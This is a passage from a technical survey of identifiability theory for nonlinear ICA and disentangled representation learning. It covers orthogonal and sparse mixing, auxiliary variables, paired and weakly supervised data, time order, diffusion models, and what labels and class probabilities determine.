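With three factors, the choice of polar coordinates can be ambiguous. If positions are uniformly distributed inside a solid ball, then distance from the centre, latitude and longitude are independent and have orthogonal effects, whichever axis we measure them from. Coordinates measured from a tilted axis therefore meet the same conditions, but they mix the original latitude and longitude. *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* constructs such false solutions for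 every rotation-invariant distribution with a smooth density. It also proves a local identifiability result for orthogonal mixing. No smooth deformation can turn the true mixing function into a false one while keeping the Jacobian's columns orthogonal, the distribution of observations the same and the function unchanged near the ends of the factors' ranges. False solutions that no such deformation reaches may still exist.

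### The 2026 theorem for orthogonal effects

Simon and colleagues prove full identifiability, up to order and a separate stretching of each coordinate, by adding three conditions to orthogonality.

The mixing function must be real-analytic, which means that it equals its Taylor series near every point. Its values in any small region therefore determine it everywhere.

If we express each factor as a percentile between 0 and 1, the mixing function must also extend smoothly to the closed box, which includes the endpoints, and every factor must still have its own effect there. Pushing one factor to its limit must not cancel another factor's effect or send the observation to infinity. Polar coordinates meet this condition on a quarter of a ring, away from the centre, but not on a full disc, because direction has no effect at distance zero.

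The least familiar condition concerns how the directions of the factors' effects change when several factors vary together. It uses the factorisation $J_g = Q_g D_g$, where the diagonal matrix $D_g$ contains the strengths of the factors' effects and $Q_g$ their directions. For two models of the same images, the matrix $R = Q_g^\top Q_{g'}$ compares their directions at the same image. If at some point the derivatives of $R$ of every order along each separate coordinate are zero, its mixed derivatives there must also be zero. A rotation by an angle $u_1 u_2$ would break this rule at the origin, since it stays constant when either coordinate varies alone but changes when both vary. Simon and colleagues argue that such a change would be a mechanism belonging to no single factor. However, they state the rule for pairs of models, so whether one mixing function qualifies depends on which others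 are in the class.

The proof then works inwards from the corners of the box of factor values:

1. The map $h$ takes the closed box to itself smoothly and invertibly, so it takes faces to faces and edges to edges.
2. On each face, this forces one column of $R$ to lie along a coordinate axis. Along an edge, where several faces meet, it forces every column to do so. $R$ is then a reordering with possible sign changes, and it is constant along the edge.
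3. At a corner, edges run in every coordinate direction, so all the single-coordinate derivatives of $R$ are zero. By the joint-variation rule, the mixed derivatives are zero as well.
4. A real-analytic function whose derivatives all vanish at a point is constant. $R$ is therefore the same reordering everywhere, and each coordinate of $h$ depends on only one coordinate.

When the factors are independent, the theorem also requires that at most one be Gaussian, because otherwise a fixed rotation could remain undetermined. This requirement would not be enough without the condition at the ends of the ranges. Suppose size and colour are uniform, and an instrument stretches each into a Gaussian reading. We can then rotate the readings to obtain another pair of independent factors with orthogonal effects, even though neither original factor is Gaussian. The theorem excludes this case only because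 the stretching sends the ends of each range to infinity. For the same reason, it excludes an ordinary linear mixture of unbounded factors, which linear ICA can handle if at most one is Gaussian, so it does not fully generalise the linear theorem.

A second version of the theorem allows dependent factors, if their ranges are bounded and every combination of values can occur. Large squares can tend to be red, as long as large blue squares and small red ones are also possible. Simon and colleagues give the example of altitude and temperature, which are correlated in nature, but a heated room on a mountain is both high and warm. Without such a condition, any set of observed quantities could count as its own factors, since the identity map has orthogonal columns. The proof depends on which combinations are possible, not on how common they are. It relies most on combinations in which every factor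 is at an extreme, and these may be the rarest in a real dataset.

Simon and colleagues tested the theorem with normalizing flows, which are invertible networks that can be trained directly on an exact probability density. They trained 720 models on artificial data with 3, 6 or 9 factors. The factors were independent in half the runs and dependent in the rest, and the mixing was either conformal or more generally orthogonal. The models fitted the data about equally well with and without the orthogonality penalty, but they recovered the factors much better with it. With six independent factors, the average correlation between each learned coordinate and the true factor it was paired with was 0.71 without the penalty and 0.96 with it. A standard VAE, whose training already favours orthogonal directions, scored 0.82. Results were similar for dependent factors.

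The true mixing functions were orthogonal by design, so these experiments show that training can find the solution when the assumptions hold, but not that the assumptions hold for photographs. Recovery was worse with nine factors, partly because some models converged to solutions in which the space of codes folded over itself. Adding a penalty at the boundary made this less likely but required some knowledge of the range of the data. The method also computes a full Jacobian at every training step, which takes too much computation for images.

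### Separate or sparse effects

Another approach relies on assumptions about which pixels each factor changes. Matthes, Han and Shen (2026) prove several theorems of this kind in *Mechanistic Independence*, none of which requires the factors to be statistically independent. Their simplest condition is that different factors change entirely different pixels, as when a picture contains two squares that never overlap. A learner whose factors also change separate pixels then recovers each square's factors as a block, up to the order of the blocks and any invertible change within each one. Each block must be irreducible, meaning that it cannot be split into parts with separate effects. The size and hue of one square change some of the same pixels, so the theorem does not guarantee that the learner separates them.

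A weaker condition allows overlap, provided that, of any two factors, each changes some pixel that the other does not. Zheng, Ng and Zhang proved in 2022 that such sparse influence can make nonlinear ICA identifiable. Matthes and colleagues extend the idea to dependent factors and to factors with several dimensions. The learner's Jacobian must have no more non-zero entries than the true one, and a further condition excludes cases where effects happen to cancel. A third version requires the true factors to give a strictly sparser Jacobian than any description that mixes them. Matthes and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can optimise this criterion directly in practice.

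The single square does not meet the overlap condition. Moving it sideways changes pixels along two edges, enlarging it changes pixels along all four, and recolouring it changes all its pixels, so each set contains the previous one. A preference for sparsity can also lead to the wrong factors. If we record the position of the left edge instead of the centre, enlarging the square with that edge fixed changes pixels along only three edges, so this description is sparser. But enlarging the square around its centre now changes both the recorded position and the size. Orthogonality instead favours the centre, because enlarging the square from a fixed left edge and moving it right both brighten the right edge.

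Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Dictionary Learning*, ask what a learner can still recover under weaker assumptions. They compare the factors that influence two groups of observed quantities. If the first group depends on size and colour and the second on colour and position, a learner can separate all three factors from one another. The guarantee requires a smooth, invertible mixing function and a learner biased towards sparse dependencies. It guarantees nothing if every factor influences every observed quantity, as with a moving square that can reach any pixel.

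### Restrictions on the factor distribution

Kivva and colleagues (2022) showed that factors can be identifiable if each follows a mixture of Gaussians and the mixing function is piecewise affine, or made of linear pieces with shifts, like a network with ReLU activations. *Kinks vs. Smoothness* (Manring and Huang, 2026) summarises the result as recovery up to order, scale and a shift. A mixture of Gaussians with different centres and shapes usually changes when rotated, unlike a single round Gaussian.

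*Beyond ICA* (Wu, 2026) generalises this into an argument about symmetry and does not require the mixing function to be continuous or invertible. It requires three other conditions. First, no change of coordinates consisting of a linear map and a shift may leave the Gaussian mixture unchanged. Second, each piece of the mixing function must have a boundary, visible in the data, where that piece alone switches on or off. Third, no two combinations of a Gaussian and a piece may produce the same Gaussian in the observations. These conditions determine the mixing function and the factor distribution up to one linear map and a shift. If the factors are also independent within each Gaussian of the mixture, in both the true model and the learner's, only their order, scale and shift remain undetermined. The theorem assumes as many observed quantities as factors, so it does not directly cover images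 with thousands of pixels.

Manring and Huang assume the reverse, a smooth mixing function and a factor distribution with a kink. Their main example is the Laplace distribution, whose density has a sharp peak. The factors are identifiable up to order, sign and a shift if they are independent and all follow the same known distribution of this kind, and if the mixing function and its inverse are real-analytic. Each kink produces a crease in the density of the observations, along the surface where that factor takes its most likely value. A real-analytic mixing function cannot create or remove a crease, so the creases in the learner's model must match the true ones. The rotated-Gaussian construction fails here because it would itself need a kink.

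Manring and Huang point out that real-analytic functions on a bounded range can approximate any smooth function, including the false solutions, as closely as we like. Some bounded distributions, such as one with a triangular density, are therefore identifiable in theory but not in practice. Any finite sample from a Laplace distribution also lies within a bounded range, so recovery from it must depend on the false solutions being harder for the network to approximate.

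None of these theorems tells us how many images a learner needs. Jiang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, derives a sample size, but only for data with an auxiliary variable. For $d$ factors, an error of $\epsilon$ and a failure probability of $\delta$, the number of samples grows in proportion to

$$\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^2 \Delta},$$

where $\Delta$ measures how informative the auxiliary variable is. As it becomes uninformative, the number grows without limit, which is consistent with the impossibility theorem. The formula implies that a hundred times more data should reduce the error to a tenth. Jiang's own experiments did not show this. In the first configuration where more data helped at all, the fitted trend implies that a hundredfold increase would reduce the error by less than 1%.

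### Do these results overturn the impossibility theorem?

Simon and colleagues' result does not contradict the impossibility theorem, although they write that it "directly challenges the widely accepted impossibility result". The theorem is about arbitrary generative models, but their learner considers only orthogonal mixing functions, and the true one has to be among them. Orthogonality is an inductive bias of the kind that Locatello and colleagues said recovery requires.

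The false solutions of Theorem 1 still exist under the new theorem. For example, if size and colour are both uniform between 0 and 1 and observed directly, blending them with the 45-degree rotation from the previous section gives factors that still reproduce the data exactly. The effects of these blended factors are at right angles only where size and colour are equally far from 0.5, so a learner that requires orthogonality rejects them, even though nothing in the data rules them out. Simon and colleagues say their condition "shifts the inductive bias" from statistical independence to independent effects.

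Their stronger defence is to make orthogonality part of the definition of a factor, but someone who wants to recover the quantities that produced the images would still need a reason to believe that those quantities have orthogonal effects. The definition would exclude the blend as a rival set of factors. It would also mean that size and brightness are not separate factors of the square on a black background, although anyone drawing it can set them separately.

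The theorems are therefore compatible. The 2026 result shows that recovery without labels is sometimes possible with neither independent factors nor a narrow family of mixing functions, but Locatello and colleagues had not made the broader claim that one or the other is always required.

### Which assumptions can we check?

Zheng and colleagues write that identifiability assumptions are rarely verifiable in practice. Most available checks can only provide evidence against an assumption. For example, we can test whether the learned coordinates are independent, but we learn little if they are, because a Darmois solution also passes.

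We can also train a flexible model with and without the orthogonality penalty. If the penalty makes the fit to the data clearly worse, and poor training isn't the cause, then orthogonality or one of the accompanying assumptions is probably false. A good fit doesn't show that they are true, because on the round field, for example, a polar model fits perfectly even if the machine uses two rails.

We cannot easily tell from a sample whether all combinations of factor values can occur, because a missing combination may be impossible or just rare. The answer also depends on the coordinates we use. Positions on a disc cover every combination of distance and direction from the centre, but not every combination of $x$ and $y$. A finite sample also cannot distinguish a true kink from a very sharp bend, although the theorem for Laplace-like factors depends on the difference.

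Orthogonality is easy to test if we can change one factor at a time. We could render the square, move it slightly, return it and enlarge it slightly, then multiply the two resulting changes in the image pixel by pixel and add up the products. A sum far from zero would show that the assumption fails for those factors. But this test requires images that we know differ in only one factor, and individual unlabelled images don't provide that information.

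## What pairs, groups, time and side information determine

Pairs of images known to differ in only one factor can rule out false solutions, as well as test an assumption about the mixing function. In the blends built to prove the impossibility theorem, every coordinate changes when only size changes. A learner that sees the same square at two sizes, and knows that only one factor changed, can therefore reject all of these blends. Rankings, time order and records of where an image came from also rule out some false solutions, though often fewer than one would expect.

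### Matching more than the images

Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, treat weak supervision as a larger distribution for the learner to match. An unsupervised learner only has to generate images with the right probabilities. A weakly supervised learner has to generate the images together with whatever else we recorded about them. They analyse three kinds of record:

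- **Restricted labelling** gives the values of some of the factors for each image, such as the size of every square but not its colour or position.
- **Match pairing** gives two images that share the values of a known set of factors, with the other factors drawn afresh. The values themselves are not on record. It is easier to photograph different people in the same glasses than to define labels for styles of glasses.
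- **Rank pairing** gives two images drawn independently and says which has the larger value of one factor.

A group of many images that share a factor is a source of matched pairs, since any two of its members form one.

### Consistency and restrictiveness

To work out what each record guarantees, Shu and colleagues split disentanglement into two properties. Let $\hat z$ be the learner's coordinates, $\hat g$ its generator, and $m_I(x)$ the true values, in image $x$, of the factors in a set $I$. Write $\bar I$ for all the other factors. The coordinates $\hat z_I$ are consistent with the factors in $I$ if

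$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\| m_I(\hat g(\hat z_I, \hat z_{\bar I})) - m_I(\hat g(\hat z_I, \hat z'_{\bar I})) \big\|^2 = 0,$$

where $\hat z_{\bar I}$ and $\hat z'_{\bar I}$ are two independent draws given $\hat z_I$. If $I$ contains only size, this means that holding the size coordinate still holds the size still, whatever the other coordinates do.

Restrictiveness is about what happens when the size coordinate moves. It requires

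$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\| m_{\bar I}(\hat g(\hat z_I, \hat z_{\bar I})) - m_{\bar I}(\hat g(\hat z'_I, \hat z_{\bar I})) \big\|^2 = 0,$$

so that changing the size coordinate alone leaves colour and position as they were. The coordinates disentangle the factors in $I$ if both properties hold. Because each formula redraws some coordinates conditionally on the others, neither needs the factors to be independent.

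Write $C(I)$ for consistency and $R(I)$ for restrictiveness. Shu and colleagues prove several rules for combining them, starting with the complement rule:

$$C(I) \Leftrightarrow R(\bar I).$$

This follows directly from the two definitions. If size stays fixed when every coordinate except the size coordinate changes, then those other coordinates affect only the other factors, and the reverse is also true.

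If consistency holds for the factor sets $I$ and $J$, it also holds for their union (the union rule) and their intersection (the intersection rule). Both rules also apply to restrictiveness.

Their main theorem is that a learner that exactly matches the enlarged distribution, for any of the three records on the factors in $I$, achieves $C(I)$. For matched pairs, the two images in every real pair have the same true values of the factors in $I$. The learner's pairs have the same distribution as the real ones, so they share those values too. The learner makes its pairs by keeping $\hat z_I$ and redrawing the rest, which is the comparison in the consistency formula, so $C(I)$ holds. For rankings, suppose two of the learner's images had equal size coordinates but different true sizes. Then small changes to the coordinates would produce wrongly ranked pairs with positive probability, and the distributions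 would not match.

The theorem also assumes that every factor can be determined from the image and that the generator and encoder are continuous in the continuous factors. It covers discrete factors too, although a ranking only makes sense for a single factor whose values have an order.

### Why labelling size does not disentangle it

Suppose each image shows an object whose size $t$ is uniform between 0 and 1. Its shape (how elongated it is) and its colour are standard Gaussians, and all three factors are independent. We label the size of every image. The learner's first coordinate is the size, $\hat z_1 = t$, and its other two coordinates $u$ and $v$ are independent standard Gaussians. It generates an object of size $t$ with

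$$\text{shape} = u\cos 2\pi t - v \sin 2\pi t, \qquad \text{colour} = u \sin 2\pi t + v \cos 2\pi t.$$

For any fixed size, this rotates an isotropic Gaussian, which leaves the distribution unchanged. Shape and colour therefore have the right distribution at every size, and the learner matches the joint distribution of images and size labels exactly.

Now take $u = 1$ and $v = 0$. At size 0 the object has shape 1 and colour 0. Raising only the size coordinate to 0.25 makes the rotation a quarter turn, and the object then has shape 0 and colour 1. All three factors have changed, so restrictiveness fails, although consistency holds. Pairs matched on size and rankings by size don't rule out the rotated model, because it reproduces them too. Shu and colleagues use a version of this counterexample to prove that none of the three records on a factor is sufficient for restrictiveness.

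This matters more for editing an object than for measuring its size. The first coordinate gives the size without error, but changing that coordinate to enlarge the object also changes its shape and colour.

Adding pairs that share shape and colour but differ in size guarantees $C(\{\text{shape}, \text{colour}\})$, which by the complement rule is $R(\text{size})$. Together with the size labels, these pairs disentangle size. The rotated model fails $R(\text{size})$, since its images with the same $u$ and $v$ but different sizes have different shapes. Matched pairs for each factor separately disentangle all three, because the union rule combines $C(\text{shape})$ and $C(\text{colour})$ into $C(\{\text{shape}, \text{colour}\})$, and likewise for the other factors. The intersection rule is useful when no single factor is easy to hold fixed on its own. If some pairs share size and shape and others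 share shape and colour, the shape coordinate must be consistent.

The intersection rule for consistency and the union rule for restrictiveness also require that any possible combination of factor values can be reached from any other by changing the factors in $I$ and the factors in $J$ in turn, without passing through impossible combinations. Suppose every square is either small and blue or large and red, with a little variation within each type. A learner could record position the right way round for one type and mirrored for the other. Changing only size or only colour never turns one type into the other, so neither change moves the square, but changing both together can make it jump to the mirrored position.

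Shu and colleagues call a signal sufficient only if some learning procedure succeeds with it for every source in the class, so the guarantee cannot depend on a helpful inductive bias. A network may still do better than the guarantee; in their training runs, consistency and restrictiveness were strongly correlated, although neither implies the other.

### Pairs in which an unknown set of factors changed

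Match pairing requires somebody to know which factors the two images share. The pair model of Locatello and colleagues drops this requirement. Each pair shares a random set $S$ of the $d$ factors, and the learner knows only how many factors changed, $k$, which is the same for every pair. Their theorem recovers every factor up to order and a separate stretching, given unlimited pairs and the following assumptions:

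- The factors are independent and continuous, and the redrawn values have the same distribution as the originals.
- The mixing function is smooth and invertible, with a smooth inverse.
- For every factor $i$, two independently drawn shared sets $S$ and $S'$ have a positive probability of having only $i$ in common: $P(S \cap S' = \{i\}) > 0$.

They describe these assumptions as strictly weaker than those of Shu and colleagues. The assumptions about annotation are weaker, but Shu and colleagues allow dependent and discrete factors, which this theorem excludes.

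Three factors with one change satisfy the last condition. Pairs in which only position changes share size and colour, and pairs in which only size changes share colour and position, so the two sets meet in colour alone. With four factors and one change, each shared set leaves out a single factor, and any two of them have at least two factors in common. The condition as printed then fails. In general, two sets of $d - k$ factors must overlap in at least $d - 2k$, so the condition requires $k \ge (d-1)/2$. Applied to the benchmark collections, this gives:

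| Collection | Number of factors | Smallest number of changes the condition allows |
|---|---|---|
| Cars3D | 3 | 1 |
| dSprites | 5 | 2 |
| Shapes3D | 6 | 3 |
| MPI3D | 7 | 3 |

This is awkward, because the motivation for the model is that few factors change between nearby frames of a video. (Most of the factors in these collections are also discrete, which the theorem doesn't cover.)

Fortunately, the proof needs less than the printed condition. Its core is an argument about which coordinates stay put:

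1. For each shared set $S$, the learner must have a set $T$ of $d-k$ coordinates that agree between the two images. Smoothness and invertibility prevent $T$ from varying between pairs with the same $S$.
2. The factors outside $S$ were redrawn and the coordinates in $T$ did not move, so those coordinates depend only on the factors in $S$.
3. Take a second shared set $S'$, with coordinates $T'$. Any coordinate in both $T$ and $T'$ depends only on factors in both $S$ and $S'$. An invertible map cannot produce more coordinates than the number of factors they depend on, and counting on this basis shows that $T \cap T'$ and $S \cap S'$ have the same size.
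4. If $S \cap S'$ contains only factor $i$, exactly one coordinate depends on $i$ alone.

The third step also works with more than two sets. Suppose the factors are size, colour, position and brightness, and one factor changes per pair. Three of the shared sets then contain size, and they leave out colour, position and brightness respectively. Size is the only factor in all three. Intersecting $T$ with $T'$ and then with a third set, and counting again each time, leaves one coordinate that depends on size alone. The conclusion therefore holds for any number of factors when one changes per pair, as long as every factor sometimes changes alone. For larger $k$, it is enough that for any two factors, some pairs keep the first and change the second.

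The published proof also includes the claim, which is too strong, that for a single fixed $S$ the coordinates outside $T$ depend only on the factors outside $S$. The rotated model is a counterexample because its coordinates $u$ and $v$ still depend on size when size is always shared and the other two factors are always redrawn. The theorem still holds because the four steps above don't use that claim.

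Locatello and colleagues turn the theorem into a training method by modifying the β-VAE. For each pair, the method compares the encoder's two distributions coordinate by coordinate and treats the $d-k$ coordinates with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence as shared. It then replaces both distributions for each shared coordinate with an average, so the code can hold only one value of that coordinate for the pair. When $k$ is unknown, the method averages every coordinate whose divergence is below the midpoint between the smallest and the largest. This always picks the right coordinates if the encoder is already disentangled, but it is not guaranteed to do so while the encoder is still learning.

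The two observations in a pair can come from different instruments. In *Multi-view causal representation learning with partial observability*, Yao, Xu and colleagues (2024) consider several simultaneous views, each a nonlinear mixture of only some of the factors. The factors may influence one another. They prove that a learner can recover the factors that a set of views shares, up to a smooth invertible map. If a camera records an object's size and colour and a touch sensor records its size and weight, the shared factor is size. If both also record shape, the learner recovers size and shape as a block, but this result doesn't separate them.

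### An auxiliary variable

Let the auxiliary variable $u$ again be the machine that printed each square, but suppose there are now several machines. Identification from $u$ assumes that size, colour and position are independent among the squares from any one machine, and that all the machines turn factor values into pictures in the same way. The factors can still be dependent across the whole collection, for example if one machine prints mostly large red squares and another mostly small blue ones.

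A linear example shows why such a record helps. Let size and colour be Gaussian for each machine, and consider the blends $a \cdot \text{size} + b \cdot \text{colour}$ and $a \cdot \text{size} - b \cdot \text{colour}$. Their covariance is

$$a^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\text{size}) - b^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\text{colour}).$$

With one machine, we can choose $a$ and $b$ to make the covariance zero, and the blends are then independent. With two machines, the same $a$ and $b$ must work for both, which is possible only if the ratio of size variance to colour variance is the same in each. If one machine varies the size a lot and the colour a little, and the other does the opposite, the blends will be correlated for at least one machine, which shows that they are not the original factors. A difference in average size does not help, because covariance does not depend on averages.

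Nonlinear mixing requires more variation. Choose a reference machine $u_0$ and let $q_i(z_i, u) = \log p(z_i|u) - \log p(z_i|u_0)$ record how the distribution of factor $i$ differs between machines. The subtraction removes the terms that come from the mixing function, since that is the same for every machine. If the learner's coordinates are also independent given the machine, then for any two of them, $\hat z_j$ and $\hat z_l$, the mixed second derivative must vanish, much as in the linear proof:

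$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[ q_i''\, \frac{\partial z_i}{\partial \hat z_j}\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial \hat z_l} + q_i'\, \frac{\partial^2 z_i}{\partial \hat z_j\, \partial \hat z_l} \right] = 0.$$

For $n$ factors, the derivatives of $z_i$ give $2n$ unknown terms. Each machine besides the reference gives one equation. If $2n$ machines give linearly independent coefficients, all the unknown terms must be zero. In particular, no true factor can depend on two of the learner's coordinates, which is coordinate-wise recovery. Including the reference, the total is $2n+1$ machines, or seven for size, colour and position. If the distributions are Gaussian and only their means shift, every $q_i''$ is zero and no number of machines is enough.

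Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2019) introduced this general framework. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* builds it into a variational autoencoder, the identifiable VAE or iVAE, by replacing the fixed prior with one that depends on $u$:

$$p(z|u) = \prod_{i} \frac{Q_i(z_i)}{Z_i(u)} \exp\Big[\sum_{j=1}^{m} T_{i,j}(z_i)\,\lambda_{i,j}(u)\Big].$$

This is an exponential family. The functions $T_{i,j}$, such as $z_i$ and $z_i^2$ for a Gaussian, are the same for every machine, and only their weights $\lambda_{i,j}$ change. Subtracting the log-density for the reference machine leaves a linear system in the $nm$ functions $T_{i,j}$, so $nm + 1$ values of $u$ are enough if the differences in the weights are linearly independent. For Gaussians whose means and variances both change, $m = 2$, so $2n+1$ values are again enough. Solving the system gives the linear relation between the true and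 learned $T$ quoted in the first section, plus a constant. Unlike the earlier framework, this one allows added noise and more pixels than factors.

### Time order

Time can serve as the auxiliary variable in two ways. Time-contrastive learning, which Hyvärinen and Morioka introduced in 2016, uses the position in the series. It cuts a recording into segments and trains a network to predict which segment an observation came from. The network can do this only through features whose distribution changes between segments, and its last layer learns a linear mixture of the functions $T_{i,j}$, for example of the squared factors. Linear ICA then separates them. As with the machines, the factors' distributions, typically their variances, must change between segments, and in different ways for different factors.

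Permutation-contrastive learning, from the same two authors in 2017, handles that case by using the previous observation as the auxiliary variable. A network learns to tell real consecutive observations from pairs drawn from a shuffled sequence. Each factor must depend on its own past, and it cannot be a Gaussian process or a pointwise transformation of one. The method excludes Gaussian processes because a rotation can mix two of them without changing their joint distribution, at one moment or across time, if their autocorrelations decay at the same rate.

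SlowVAE, by Klindt and colleagues (2020), assumes instead that factors usually change little from frame to frame and occasionally jump. It models the probability of a transition as proportional to

$$\exp\Big(-\lambda \sum_i |z_{i,t} - z_{i,t-1}|^{\alpha}\Big), \qquad \alpha < 2.$$

When $\alpha = 1$ and only size changes, by 1, the sum of the absolute changes is 1. In coordinates rotated by 45 degrees, both coordinates change by about 0.71, and the sum rises to 1.41. The true coordinates therefore make the observed transitions more probable. At $\alpha = 2$, the Gaussian case, the sum of the squared changes is 1 in both coordinate systems, so neither is preferred. Under the sparse model, the factors are identifiable up to order and sign. Each factor's value has to vary from one frame to the next, independently of the changes in the others.

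### Fewer machines when each factor affects only some observations

Seven machines for three factors may already be hard to find, and ten factors would need twenty-one. *Synergy Between Sufficient Changes and Sparse Mixing Procedure for Disentangled Representation Learning* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of machines needed by combining an auxiliary variable with sparse mixing. If a factor has no effect on some observed quantity, its terms drop out of part of the system of equations, so fewer equations can determine the remaining terms.

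If $r$ factors influence one group of observed quantities but not a second, separate group, $2r+1$ values of the auxiliary variable are enough to recover each of those factors. This assumes that the distributions vary in sufficiently different ways and that the learner finds a model with as few links between factors and observations as possible. With ten factors and $r = 2$, five values are enough instead of twenty-one. If every factor influences every observation, as with the freely moving square, sparsity doesn't reduce the number, which is again $2n+1$ for $n$ factors.

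Li and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data, penalizing the absolute size of the Jacobian's entries as a proxy for the number of links. On one data set with only two values of the auxiliary variable, the average correlation between true and learned factors was 0.95 for their method, 0.76 for the iVAE and 0.86 for SlowVAE. With eight values, the scores were 0.97, 0.92 and 0.92, respectively. With a single value, their method also did poorly, as expected if some change is essential.

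They read these results as support for the theory, but the result for two values goes beyond it, since the theorem requires three even for $r = 1$. Either the condition is stricter than necessary for these data or the network's inductive bias compensated for the missing value, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### Diffusion models with a labelled style

A diffusion model learns to generate images by removing noise from corrupted ones. *Can Diffusion Models Disentangle?* (Wang, Mirza and colleagues, 2025) examines when such a model can separate an observed "style", such as who is speaking, from an unobserved "content", such as what the person says. This is a case of restricted labelling with two blocks of factors, and the blocks must be independent.

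Wang and colleagues train a network that receives the corrupted observation, the style, and a short code computed from a lightly corrupted copy. Training penalises the code if it carries more information about the observation than a set limit. If that limit is close to the amount of information in the content, the code has to use its capacity for content, because the network already has the style. They prove that the mutual information between code and style is then close to zero, provided that the noise is small and the densities and mixing function are smooth enough. A user would have to guess the right limit, since nobody knows in advance how much information the content carries.

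Making a code independent of style also doesn't guarantee that changing the style will preserve the content. In the rotated model, with size as the style and shape and colour as the content, the code $(u, v)$ is independent of size, yet changing the size while keeping the code fixed alters the shape and colour. The altered samples look realistic as a collection, but an individual sample may not keep its content. Wang and colleagues call this problem content distortion. They suggest that speech and image methods often avoid it in practice because the data have helpful structure that researchers have yet to describe theoretically.

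Their remedy is a second sample with the same content and a style that is nearly independent of the first sample's style, given the content. The network computes the code from the second sample and uses it to restore the first. This code can carry almost no information about the first sample's style beyond what the content reveals, and the theorem guarantees that changing the style preserves the content, up to a small error. Shu and colleagues' rules point to the same combination, since style labels give consistency for style and pairs that share content give consistency for content. Neither result separates individual factors within the content.

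Content distortion doesn't arise if content and style occupy perpendicular linear subspaces that together span the observation space. For independent subspaces, Wang and colleagues also prove in the published version that training on a finite sample converges to the right solution, which most identifiability theorems don't address.

### What each signal presupposes about the data

All these results constrain the learner with an assumption about how the data were collected. If the assumption is wrong, the learner can fit the data well and still return the wrong factors. This risk is greater for signals that are easier to collect. Someone who arranges matched photographs can check what stays the same, but nobody controls what changes between two video frames.

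| Signal | What the collection must ensure | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Labels or rankings for one factor | Annotators judge that factor and nothing else | Bright squares look larger, so a ranking by size is partly a ranking by brightness |
| Pairs that share a known factor | All the other factors vary freely within pairs | The photographer keeps the same toy and also the same lamp |
| Pairs with an unknown difference | The number of changes is fixed and known, and for any two factors some pairs keep one and change the other | Two joints of a robot arm always move together |
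| Several simultaneous views | The views have only the wanted factors in common | Both cameras also record the room's lighting |
| Auxiliary variable | The distributions of the factors change in enough different ways, while the mixing function stays the same | Two hospitals have different patients but also different scanners |
| Time order | Each factor changes over time in the assumed way, independently of the others | A ball shrinks in the picture as it rolls away |
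| Style labels and a second sample | The second sample has the same content and an unrelated style | A second speaker reads the same sentence but skips a word |

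## What labels determine

With factor labels, recovering the factors is ordinary regression, limited mainly by gaps in the training data. Task labels don't give the factors' values, so it isn't obvious that a network trained on task labels would recover any of the factors.

### When every factor is labelled

Suppose annotators record $y = z + n$ for each image, where the error $n$ averages zero and is independent of the factors. The expected squared error of a network $f$ then splits into two parts:

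$$\mathbb{E}\|y - f(x)\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\|z - f(g(z))\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\|n\|^2.$$

This is a special case of an identity that *Towards efficient representation identification in supervised learning* (Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) uses for more general labels. The network cannot affect the second part, so the best network makes the first part zero, which means $f(g(z)) = z$. This requires an invertible mixing function and a flexible enough network, but the factors can be dependent or Gaussian. The labels also fix the order and scale of the factors. If the mixing function is not invertible, the best prediction is an average over the factor values that could have produced the image. For a white square on a white background, that is the average size, colour and position of all such squares.

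The argument constrains the network only on images that occur in training. If no training square is wider than half the picture, any answer for wider squares meets this criterion equally well. A finite training set also leaves gaps within the range it covers. If each factor's range is divided into ten steps, labelling one image for every combination takes 1,000 images for three factors and ten million for seven. With 100 or 1,000 labels, success therefore depends on the network's inductive bias.

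Correlation between factors does not change the best predictor as long as every combination occurs, because the image still determines each factor. But it can let a predictor that relies on the wrong factor score well. Suppose 95% of large squares are red and 95% of small ones are blue. A network that reports "large" for red squares and "small" for blue ones is right 95% of the time. If all large squares are red and all small ones are blue, it is right on every training image.

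If only size is labelled, the labels don't determine what else the network represents. Sevetlidis (2026), in *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning*, shows this with a simple construction. Take a representation $r(x)$ and a last layer $c$ that predicts size from it. Append any other quantity $q(x)$, such as the colour, and let the new last layer ignore it:

$$r^q(x) = (r(x), q(x)), \qquad c^q(u, v) = c(u).$$

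The predictions are the same for every image, but a probe (a small model trained afterwards to read a factor from the representation) can now read the colour. Accurate size predictions therefore do not show whether the network has kept colour. Sevetlidis also trained networks on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which bird type correlates with background. Networks with similar accuracy had measurably different representations when their training objectives constrained them differently.

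### What class probabilities determine

A label such as "fits through the slot" carries at most one bit. However, classifiers usually minimise the cross-entropy, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability they give to the correct class. A classifier reaches the minimum only if it gives every class its true probability for every image, and those probabilities can vary smoothly with the factors.

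Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, worked out what this implies for two networks that agree on all the probabilities. In a standard classifier, the probability of class $a$ is proportional to $\exp(w_a \cdot r(x))$, where $w_a$ is a learned weight vector. Dividing the probabilities of two classes and taking logarithms gives

$$(w_a - w_b)\cdot r(x) = (w'_a - w'_b)\cdot r'(x),$$

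where the primes mark the second network. If both representations have $M$ coordinates and there are $M$ pairs of classes with linearly independent weight differences in each network, we can solve these equations to get $r'(x) = A\,r(x)$ for an invertible matrix $A$. This takes at least $M+1$ classes.

In a simulation with 18 classes and two coordinates, two networks trained from different starting weights learned almost linearly related representations. Roeder and colleagues also compared four sizes of the language model GPT-2, which predicts the next word fragment in the same way. Representations from the last layers, to which the theorem applies, were more linearly related across the four models than those from earlier layers.

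This result relates two trained networks to each other, but not to the true factors. For example, both networks could represent size + colour³ and colour. To conclude that the networks recover the true factors, we need an assumption about how the class probabilities depend on those factors.

### The cluster model

Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need to Invert the Data Generating Process*, supply one. In their model, each class $c$ has a centre $v_c$, a vector of length one, and the factors of its images scatter around that centre on the unit sphere with density

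$$p(z|c) \propto e^{\kappa\, v_c \cdot z}.$$

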